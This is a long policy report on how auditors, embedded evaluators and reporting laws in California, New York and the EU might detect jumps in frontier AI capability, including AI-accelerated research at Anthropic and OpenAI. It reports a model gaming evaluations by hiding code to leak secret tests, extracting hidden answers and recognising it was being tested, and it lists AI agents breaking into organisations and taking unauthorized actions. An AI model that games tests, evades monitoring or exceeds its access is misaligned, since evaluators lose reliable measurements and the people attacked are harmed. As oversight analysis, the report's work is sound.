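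METR also used its access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the project as her colleagues' work. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, she thought that by the autumn the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

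METR based its review on data Anthropic already had, but interpreted it differently. METR's reviewers don't work for Anthropic and don't have to decide what the company would be obliged to do if it crossed the threshold. An auditor who only checked that Anthropic had written a risk report would not have raised the question.

### Why one evaluator may still not pool what it knows

METR is well placed to compare developers because it has worked inside Anthropic and investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

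The METR team embedded at Anthropic can't share what it learns with the rest of METR, and Clubic reports that this includes METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may work for other companies too, although it says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. These restrictions make it possible for a company to let outsiders in at all, but they also mean that hiring the same evaluator at every company would not automatically create a body that pools information across companies.

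Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike the METR team, bank examiners work for an agency that supervises many banks. When several banks take the same risk, the agency can see the pattern in its examiners' reports and order the banks to change course.

Embedded teams could tell a common body whether a model had passed an agreed threshold, or how fast scores were rising on a shared index, without revealing the trade secrets behind the results. METR's estimate that progress had doubled is one such finding, since Anthropic let METR publish the number but redacted much of the evidence for it. If evaluators at OpenAI and Google published the same measurement every few months, anyone could compare the three companies. The companies would first have to agree on the index, and each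 would have some reason to prefer one that made its progress look slow to regulators or fast to investors.

### State laws for AI auditors

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

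Private regulators could hire scarce experts and update their methods faster than a legislature can. But companies could choose the most lenient regulator, so the system works only if the government can notice leniency and punish it. That is difficult when the regulator's job is to prevent a rare catastrophe. A government can count car accidents every year, but a private regulator could be careless about engineered viruses for a decade before anyone had proof.

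A regulatory market would also make it harder to pool information about developers unless the license required it. Developers are best compared by one organization that sees them all, but competition works best with many private regulators. If five regulators split six developers, most would see only one company.

California has adopted parts of this idea. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 deals with independent verification organizations. CalMatters reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has sped up implementation of the registry and of the state's standards for auditors. The standards give the state grounds to find that some of those who register as auditors aren't good enough.

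*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, because the power to verify is of little use without enough people who know how to do it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 also provides for outside auditors.

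If several states recognize the same auditors, a developer could satisfy them all with one audit, and a few auditors might serve most of the industry. If the states set conflicting requirements, developers will pay for several audits that nobody designed to fit together.

Ordinary auditors are already preparing for this work. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute AICPA and a company called AIUC. The service combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which is frequent for auditing but slow for an industry that can produce a new generation of models within weeks.

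### Who should choose the auditor?

Auditors depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, so that the labs will want to keep working with them.

Evaluators may depend on a company for access as well as money. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator whose reputation rests on its access to Anthropic would still lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped inviting it. That pressure would probably affect small decisions first, such as whether to call a finding "concerning" or "serious", or whether to dispute a redaction in public.

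In its November reports, METR openly described the redactions and expressed doubts about the threshold, which is evidence that evaluators don't always give in to soft pressure. However, Anthropic had invited this scrutiny, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It would be harder for an evaluator to resist pressure over a finding that contradicted the company's leaders just before a major release.

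A four-member expert panel convened by Newsom, which includes Hadfield, has proposed two remedies, according to CalMatters. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer chose who inspected them.

Having the state assign auditors would help most with auditors' fear of losing the next contract. An auditor that criticized one developer could still expect work from the state, perhaps at the same developer. The state could also assign one auditor to several companies and require it to compare them, which would provide the combined view across companies that private contracts tend to prevent.

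But auditors assigned by a state would have to stay on good terms with state officials instead, and those officials may have political reasons to want a harsh or mild report. A state would also find it hard to compel the informal help that METR's embedded team can get because Anthropic encourages its staff to share information.

There is also a shortage of qualified people with no ties to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report on verifying companies' claims and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has since joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but a state that excluded everyone who has worked, or is likely to work, for a developer would have few experts left to assign.

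The panel would also put a surcharge on AI companies' audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Public access to computing power could help train independent evaluators. But the surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, and a developer that can choose how much auditing to buy might buy less.

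## Which signals reveal a capability change, and who holds them?

Evidence of a new capability appears at several points, from the first tests during training to reports after an accident. The developer holds nearly all of the early evidence. Outside bodies see more as the release approaches, but by then they have less time to act on it.

### From training runs to incident reports

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and test some of them. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to light tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists a date, an amount of computing power or a model's access to new tools as possible triggers. The results normally stay inside the company. They can also understate what the finished model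 will do, because developers often wait until late in training to teach a model to use tools and work on long tasks.

A government can get a cruder signal at this stage, the size of the training run. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the AI Act's computing threshold or learning that it will. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. But the notice shows only how big a model is, which doesn't establish what it can do. The code's drafters expected its strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

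During internal deployment, employees who use a model every day may discover abilities that nobody had thought to test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the law. Six weeks of internal use could fall entirely between two of these summaries.

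For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable without waiting for a model release. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR had much of what an oversight body would need to pool information across companies, but it tried not to invite comparisons between their capabilities, and pooling would be useful because it allows those comparisons.

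Developers also know how much of their research AI does and how much computing power they give it. They choose when to publish these figures and how to define them, so increases at different companies are hard to compare. The EU code requires developers to describe how they use a model to develop other models, but sets no common measure. Ziosi and colleagues list the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the problems California still has to address.

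Pre-release tests are the first signal that outside bodies regularly receive, and they take time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR's runs could in theory finish in about a day, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more, because the software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious results.

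Public benchmark results usually come after release, and they don't cover every model. METR's list of measurements, last updated in May 2026, had no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Incident reports come last. An incident can prove that a model has an ability, but the model may have had it for months by then.

| Signal | Who holds it first | How often | Outside recipient | What it can miss |
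|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on training checkpoints | The developer's researchers | At points the developer chooses | Normally none; an embedded evaluator may see them | Abilities that appear after later training |
| Internal deployment data | The developer's staff | Continuously | California gets periodic risk summaries; METR has seen more by invitation | Abilities that staff have no reason to use |
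| AI's share of research, and computing power for it | The developer's managers | Whenever the company measures it | No regular recipient of comparable figures | Whether research is really speeding up |
| Tests before release | The developer and testers it invites | Around major releases | Institutes and evaluators by agreement; the EU AI Office through reports | Models that stay internal; abilities the testers fail to elicit |
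| Public benchmarks | Whoever runs them | Days to months after release | Everyone | Everything before release; progress beyond the hardest tasks |
| Incident reports | The developer or the victim | After an incident | State and EU authorities | Abilities that have not yet caused harm |

### One model, three estimates

An outside body that gets a model in time still has to measure it. One of the best-known measures is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

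$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

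In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours when it discarded attempts with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

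The lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would be an enormous jump. Each way of scoring can be defended. A model that breaks the rules hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and one that a hacker would want. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

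The 95% confidence interval around Sol's 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). It was this wide partly because Sol was near the limit of what the test could measure, a problem known as saturation. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

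METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This was a sensible judgment, but it shows how dependent an outside evaluator can become on the developer's data when its own test fails. Assuming that a model follows the trend is also a poor way to detect a departure from it.

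OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

METR guards against weak elicitation by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks before a full evaluation and choosing a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. After the evaluation, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, which should have reduced OpenAI's advantage in elicitation. The EU code is more demanding because it requires signatories to get at least as much out of a model as potential misusers could.

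A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation and show substantial awareness of its situation. More attempts won't help if a model fails deliberately, because it can fail every time. Misbehavior is hard to interpret for the same reason. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Like Apollo, METR thinks that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

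### What a combined index adds

Even an uneventful evaluation can have a wide margin of error. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, to be on trend and estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so a model could have twice the time horizon of its predecessor without the difference being clear.

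One remedy is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. A model's position depends on both its scores and the difficulty of the benchmarks, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Saturation is also less of a problem, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones.

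Averaging ten equally noisy tests reduces the error to about a third of that of one test, if their errors are independent. But often they are not. A developer that trains its model on benchmark-like problems may raise all ten scores at once without making the model much more useful. An average can also hide a dangerous change in a single field. If a model became far better at designing viruses but not at anything else, its overall score might hardly move.

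The index also lags, because it depends mainly on public results for models already available outside the company. It is more useful for detecting a speedup across the whole industry than for anticipating one company's next model. An evaluator with inside access could calculate a similar index earlier, as METR did when it added Anthropic's unreleased models to its estimate of the company's progress.

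### False alarms and misses

An oversight body has to decide how large a change in a score justifies an alarm. Suppose it tests six companies every quarter and compares each result with the trend. The test has an ordinary error of one point (its standard deviation), and a real jump raises a company's score by two points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects:

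| Alarm threshold | Real jumps caught | Ordinary results flagged | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter when none of the six has jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above trend | 50% | 2% | 13% |
| 1 point above trend | 84% | 16% | 65% |

The higher threshold rarely raises a false alarm but misses half of the real jumps. The lower one catches most of them, but it also raises a false alarm in about two quarters out of three. If exactly one of the year's 24 results reflects a real jump, the body can expect three or four false alarms that year with the lower threshold.

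Adding companies makes this worse. If a share $\alpha$ of ordinary results triggers an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ companies is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

At the lower threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 16% with one company, 65% with six and 87% with twelve. A developer's leaders mainly watch their own models, so they have fewer results that could set off a false alarm. An industry-wide body would need either a stricter threshold or an easy way to check its alarms.

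If the body repeats the test whenever a result passes the lower threshold, and confirms the alarm only if the second result passes too, it flags about 2.5% of ordinary results and still catches 71% of real jumps. This is much better than using the higher threshold once. At METR's usual pace, the second test would take at least another week or two. It would also help less than the calculation suggests if both tests had the same flaw. For example, repeating the Sol evaluation with the same tasks would not have settled how to score the cheating.

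These numbers are invented, and a real oversight body wouldn't know the size of a jump in advance. But it could estimate the ordinary error by testing the same model several times, and should do so before promising to detect anything.

### What companies must report by law

Reporting duties can give an authority information that its own tests would miss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require incident reports. The EU code also requires reports of new capabilities, though mainly for models on the market.

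| Rule | What triggers the report | Recipient | Deadline | Capability or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Incident |
| SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Capability only if the assessment covers it |
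| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incident |
| Both state laws | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Incident |
| EU code | A new model going on the market | EU AI Office | By release; up to 15 business days later if the office gets an interim report | Capability |
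| EU code | A material change in a model's capabilities | EU AI Office | A "reasonable" time to update the report, then five business days to share it | Capability |
| EU code | A serious incident | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states allow 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute. The EU's shortest deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including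 a model copying its own weights out of the company.

An authority's detection lag depends on the company's as well as on the deadline. If the company discovers an incident and reports it within $d$ days, then

$$\text{detection lag}_{\text{authority}} \le \text{detection lag}_{\text{company}} + d.$$

A shorter deadline reduces $d$ but doesn't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed. A report could reach the authority before the company's leaders hear of the incident only if staff were allowed to file it themselves.

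New York's definition of a critical safety incident shows why a new capability may go unreported. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists cases such as harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. This is reasonable because companies might avoid difficult tests if every bad result counted as an incident, but it also means they don't have to report some of the earliest evidence of a new capability.

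California's SB 53 has a similar gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies don't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause harm in the range of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report such a danger.

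Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended company's network, and nothing has gone wrong yet. Neither state law requires an incident report. California might learn of the ability from the next summary of internal-use risks, perhaps in June. The EU code would require a full report when the developer put the model on the European market, but not if the model stayed inside the company.

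California may not share much of what it learns either. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get an annual summary without company names, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly total could show that incidents were becoming more common, but it would come too late to warn another developer about a particular model.

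The EU code handles models already on sale better. Under the version hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a developer must update its report if more training, new tools or a larger computing budget materially changes what a model can do. Better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier assessment can also trigger an update. Even without such a trigger, a company should normally send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months. Developers may redact these reports only where national security law requires it, an exception that could matter for American companies.

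The code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The signatory must describe how it plans to develop a model over the next six months and how later models may differ. If three companies expected to reach the same dangerous level in the same quarter, the AI Office could see that before any of them had tested the finished model, but only if someone at the office compared the forecasts. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the code's drafters warned that the office's few experts were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

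## Can an outside body notice a change before a company's leadership does?

Suppose Company A's newest model gains a dangerous hacking ability on day 0. The company's testers see a suspiciously high score on day 14. They spend a week ruling out cheating and software faults, so the staff understand the result on day 21, and the company's leaders hear of it on day 28. A rival, Company B, reaches the same ability on day 90. Company A releases its model to the public on day 120.

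These dates are illustrative, but a three-month gap between rivals is realistic. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

How soon an outside body learns of the change depends on its access. An embedded evaluator who reads the same results as the staff, and interprets them as quickly, learns of it on day 21. A body that Company A notifies two weeks after its leaders find out learns of it on day 42. A body that can test the model only in the last 30 days before release receives the model on day 90 and, if its tests take ten days, learns of the change on day 100.

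| Who | Day they know | Compared with Company A's leaders | Time left before Company B has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's staff | 21 | 7 days earlier | 69 days |
| Embedded evaluator | 21 | 7 days earlier | 69 days |
| Company A's leaders | 28 | | 62 days |
| Body that Company A notifies | 42 | 14 days later | 48 days |
| Body that tests before release | 100 | 72 days later | None; Company B has had it for 10 days |

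Only the embedded evaluator notices the change before Company A's leaders do, and it is a week ahead only because the staff take that long to tell the leaders.

The body that learns on day 42 is two weeks behind Company A's leaders, but it can warn Company B 48 days before B's model has the ability. If Company B is as slow as Company A to notice its own changes, its leaders would otherwise find out on day 118, so the warning would reach them 76 days sooner. Even the body that learns on day 100 would beat them by 18 days. In general, if Company B reaches the ability at $t_B$ and its leaders have a detection lag of $L_B$, a pooled body that learns of Company A's case at $t_P$ is ahead of them when

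$$t_P < t_B + L_B .$$

A pooled body can therefore be late for the first company to reach a capability and early for all the others.

### When pooling helps

The companies have to reach the capability at different times. If Company B reached it on day 20, its leaders would know on day 48, and a body notified on day 42 would give them only six days' notice.

The body also has to be free to pass on what it knows. The METR team embedded at Anthropic is not allowed to share its findings even with the rest of METR. In the example, such a team would know about the change on day 21, but Company B would hear nothing. The less well-informed body that learns on day 42 would be more useful to Company B if its agreement with Company A allowed it to give a warning.

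A warning about one company's model also has to be useful to the other company. If Company A's model became good at hacking because of unusual training data, Company B's testers might spend weeks looking for an ability that their model doesn't have. A useful warning would include the test that revealed the ability, so that Company B could run it in a few days. It wouldn't need to explain how Company A trained the model.

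### The British institute and the cyber trend

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of how quickly a company's leaders and an outside body detect the same change. The evidence consists of dated cases, and most of the dates show when someone published a finding, which may be well after they made it.

The British institute's work on hacking is one of the better cases. The institute first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 it had found the newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, ahead of even that trend. In a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so anyone who planned a year ahead with the original figure would have prepared for models less than half as capable, by this measure,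 as the revised trend implied.

Anthropic knew about Mythos first. Its staff had the model for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and the institute could test the model only because Anthropic provided it. But the institute tests several companies' models, so it may well have been the first to see that the whole field was speeding up.

The institute's finding complicates Chris Meserole's testimony that the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. Models had been improving for years, as he said, and a policymaker who knew this would have been less surprised. But the trend had become steeper, so someone who assumed the earlier rate of improvement would still have underestimated these abilities.

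Estimates of trends also inevitably lag. The institute could revise its estimate only after testing models that didn't fit it, and the developers had those models first. Knowing the trend doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy range, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on every attempt.

### Who noticed the speedup at Anthropic?

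Anthropic's models seem to have begun improving faster around October 2025. Anthropic measured this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR later checked it from inside the company. The case is unusually informative because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus, which it revised twice.

In the first version of its filing, submitted on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings and finds that on November 2 the company added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward. The company may have meant the speedup of October 2025. Either way, it admitted that it had failed to notice a change in time despite having all the data. The admission is fairly credible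 because a company can be sued for telling investors that a problem is merely possible when it has already occurred.

The change in question is defined by a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI's contribution to research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even faster progress if it continues. The word "expects" matters because, as Anthropic told investors, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. A model's scores reveal a faster trend only after the research that produced the model is over.

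METR had raised the right question months earlier. In its review of May 8, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR also thought Anthropic's survey of its employees' use of AI was weak evidence, because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR was criticizing the argument, though, and hadn't yet measured any speedup itself. The February report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including, as METR noted, Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

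By August, Anthropic had publicly reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the same risk report that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the report covered.

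The public also couldn't see the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had already discussed Model 2 in August, so attentive readers knew it existed. But they didn't learn how the three models changed the trend until METR's assessment of November 5, between three and four months after Model 2 finished training. METR's own researchers were working at the company when the last of the three was finished, so their lag for that model was probably a matter of weeks.

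thezvi argues that the missing models made a real difference. Someone who looked only at released models could have explained the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer worked once METR added the unreleased models.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in another revision of its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, interprets the announcement as a reassessment of what future models may do, not necessarily the result of a new technical discovery. Anthropic had published documentation for its latest released model, Mythos 5.2, the day before the filing, and didn't think that model met the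 threshold.

Outsiders therefore published their assessments only shortly before Anthropic's official acknowledgment. METR wrote on November 5 that the company's July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's public findings that the company had crossed it. Yet Anthropic had warned investors on November 2 that it might "imminently" cross the threshold, which suggests that its leaders were discussing the question before METR or Cotra published. Anthropic also had forecasts for its future models that METR wasn't allowed to publish.

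It is also odd that outsiders learned of the determination, the most important update on Anthropic's own safety threshold, from a filing written for investors. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Would a comparison with other companies have helped?

The acceleration at Anthropic is a good test of pooled oversight because METR's estimate of it changes when other developers are included. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other labs.

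A pooled body might therefore have been slower to raise the alarm. The delay would have been right if Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals, which METR considers possible. But METR also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did, in which case comparing their scores would have hidden some of the speedup. To tell which explanation is right, a body would need to know how each company trained its models as well as how they scored.

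Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are just the part of METR's case that Anthropic didn't redact, and that METR relied mainly on other evidence.

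Shlegeris is probably right about why METR reached its conclusion, but his reply also shows why outsiders can't settle the dispute. METR relies on evidence it can't show Ord, so he can only argue about the evidence he can see. Public data can help a little. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used it to check whether Anthropic had sped up compared with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. However, he already knew from METR where to look, so his work doesn't show that anyone would have found the speedup from public data alone.

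Several well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speedup. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi complains, fairly, that people inside the labs had been warning about this for some time and that outsiders hadn't taken them seriously. An outside body can receive a warning on time and still discount it, particularly when the company giving it benefits from making its technology sound powerful.

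### What OpenAI measured about itself

No outside team has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI's research. OpenAI measures its own progress and publishes the results when it chooses, most recently in *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026).

OpenAI estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports an increase from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents are unreliable at some kinds of work. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models.

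Outsiders learned of the October figures within about seven weeks, which is quick for public information. In an earlier report on the same subject, published on September 6, OpenAI said that its agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. Outsiders weren't far behind in this case only because OpenAI chose to publish.

Interpreting the figures is harder. TechRadar points out that more research activity doesn't by itself mean faster scientific progress. Employees may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the success rates in March and October may not cover the same work. The median researcher's spending on agents rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. That could mean agents had become much more useful, or that employees were running more of them without getting much more done.

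The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes a figure closer to what an oversight body would want. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the frontier models it tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, which is far less than the doubling METR found at Anthropic.

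The Anthropic and OpenAI figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic is speeding up and OpenAI isn't. METR compared Anthropic's recent models with the company's own past, while the OpenAI figure compares one version of the index with another over overlapping periods. A pooled body could calculate both companies' rates in the same way, from the same starting date and with unreleased models included. OpenAI has proposed that labs track and disclose signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

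On November 20, METR published its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. An outside body that relies on its own tests of released models may therefore fall further behind as progress speeds up.

### How long a speedup can stay hidden

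A simple calculation shows why even a company with all the data might notice a speedup late. Suppose that a company's models normally improve by 14 points a year and the rate suddenly doubles to 28. After $t$ months, the newest model is

$$\frac{14}{12}\,t$$

points above the old trend. Individual models vary, so suppose that their scores typically differ from the trend by three points (one standard deviation), and that the company waits for a gap of two standard deviations, or six points, before it concludes that something has changed. That takes about five months.

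Suppose four companies speed up at the same time and a pooled body averages their latest results. If the errors in those results are independent, the average varies half as much as a single company's result. The body then needs a gap of only three points to notice the change, which it can do in about two and a half months, half the time any of the companies would need alone.

If only one of the four companies has sped up, the average rises a quarter as fast and the body takes more than ten months to notice. It would do better to look at each company separately, but it would have more false alarms. The variation of three points is invented, and a real company could also use other evidence, such as how quickly its experiments succeed. But the calculation shows that the speedups a body with pooled data could notice before any company's leaders are those that affect the whole industry and are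 too small for any one company to distinguish from chance.

### What the incidents add

Incidents come late as evidence of capability, but they can still show whether insiders or outsiders noticed a problem first.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16; OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible |
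| OpenAI agent gains access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 2026 | Australia's prime minister disclosed it on September 23 |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |
| Agents take unauthorized actions in the British institute's tests | July 25–28, 2026 | The institute disclosed it in August |

In the Hugging Face case, an outsider noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* dates OpenAI's disclosure to July 21.

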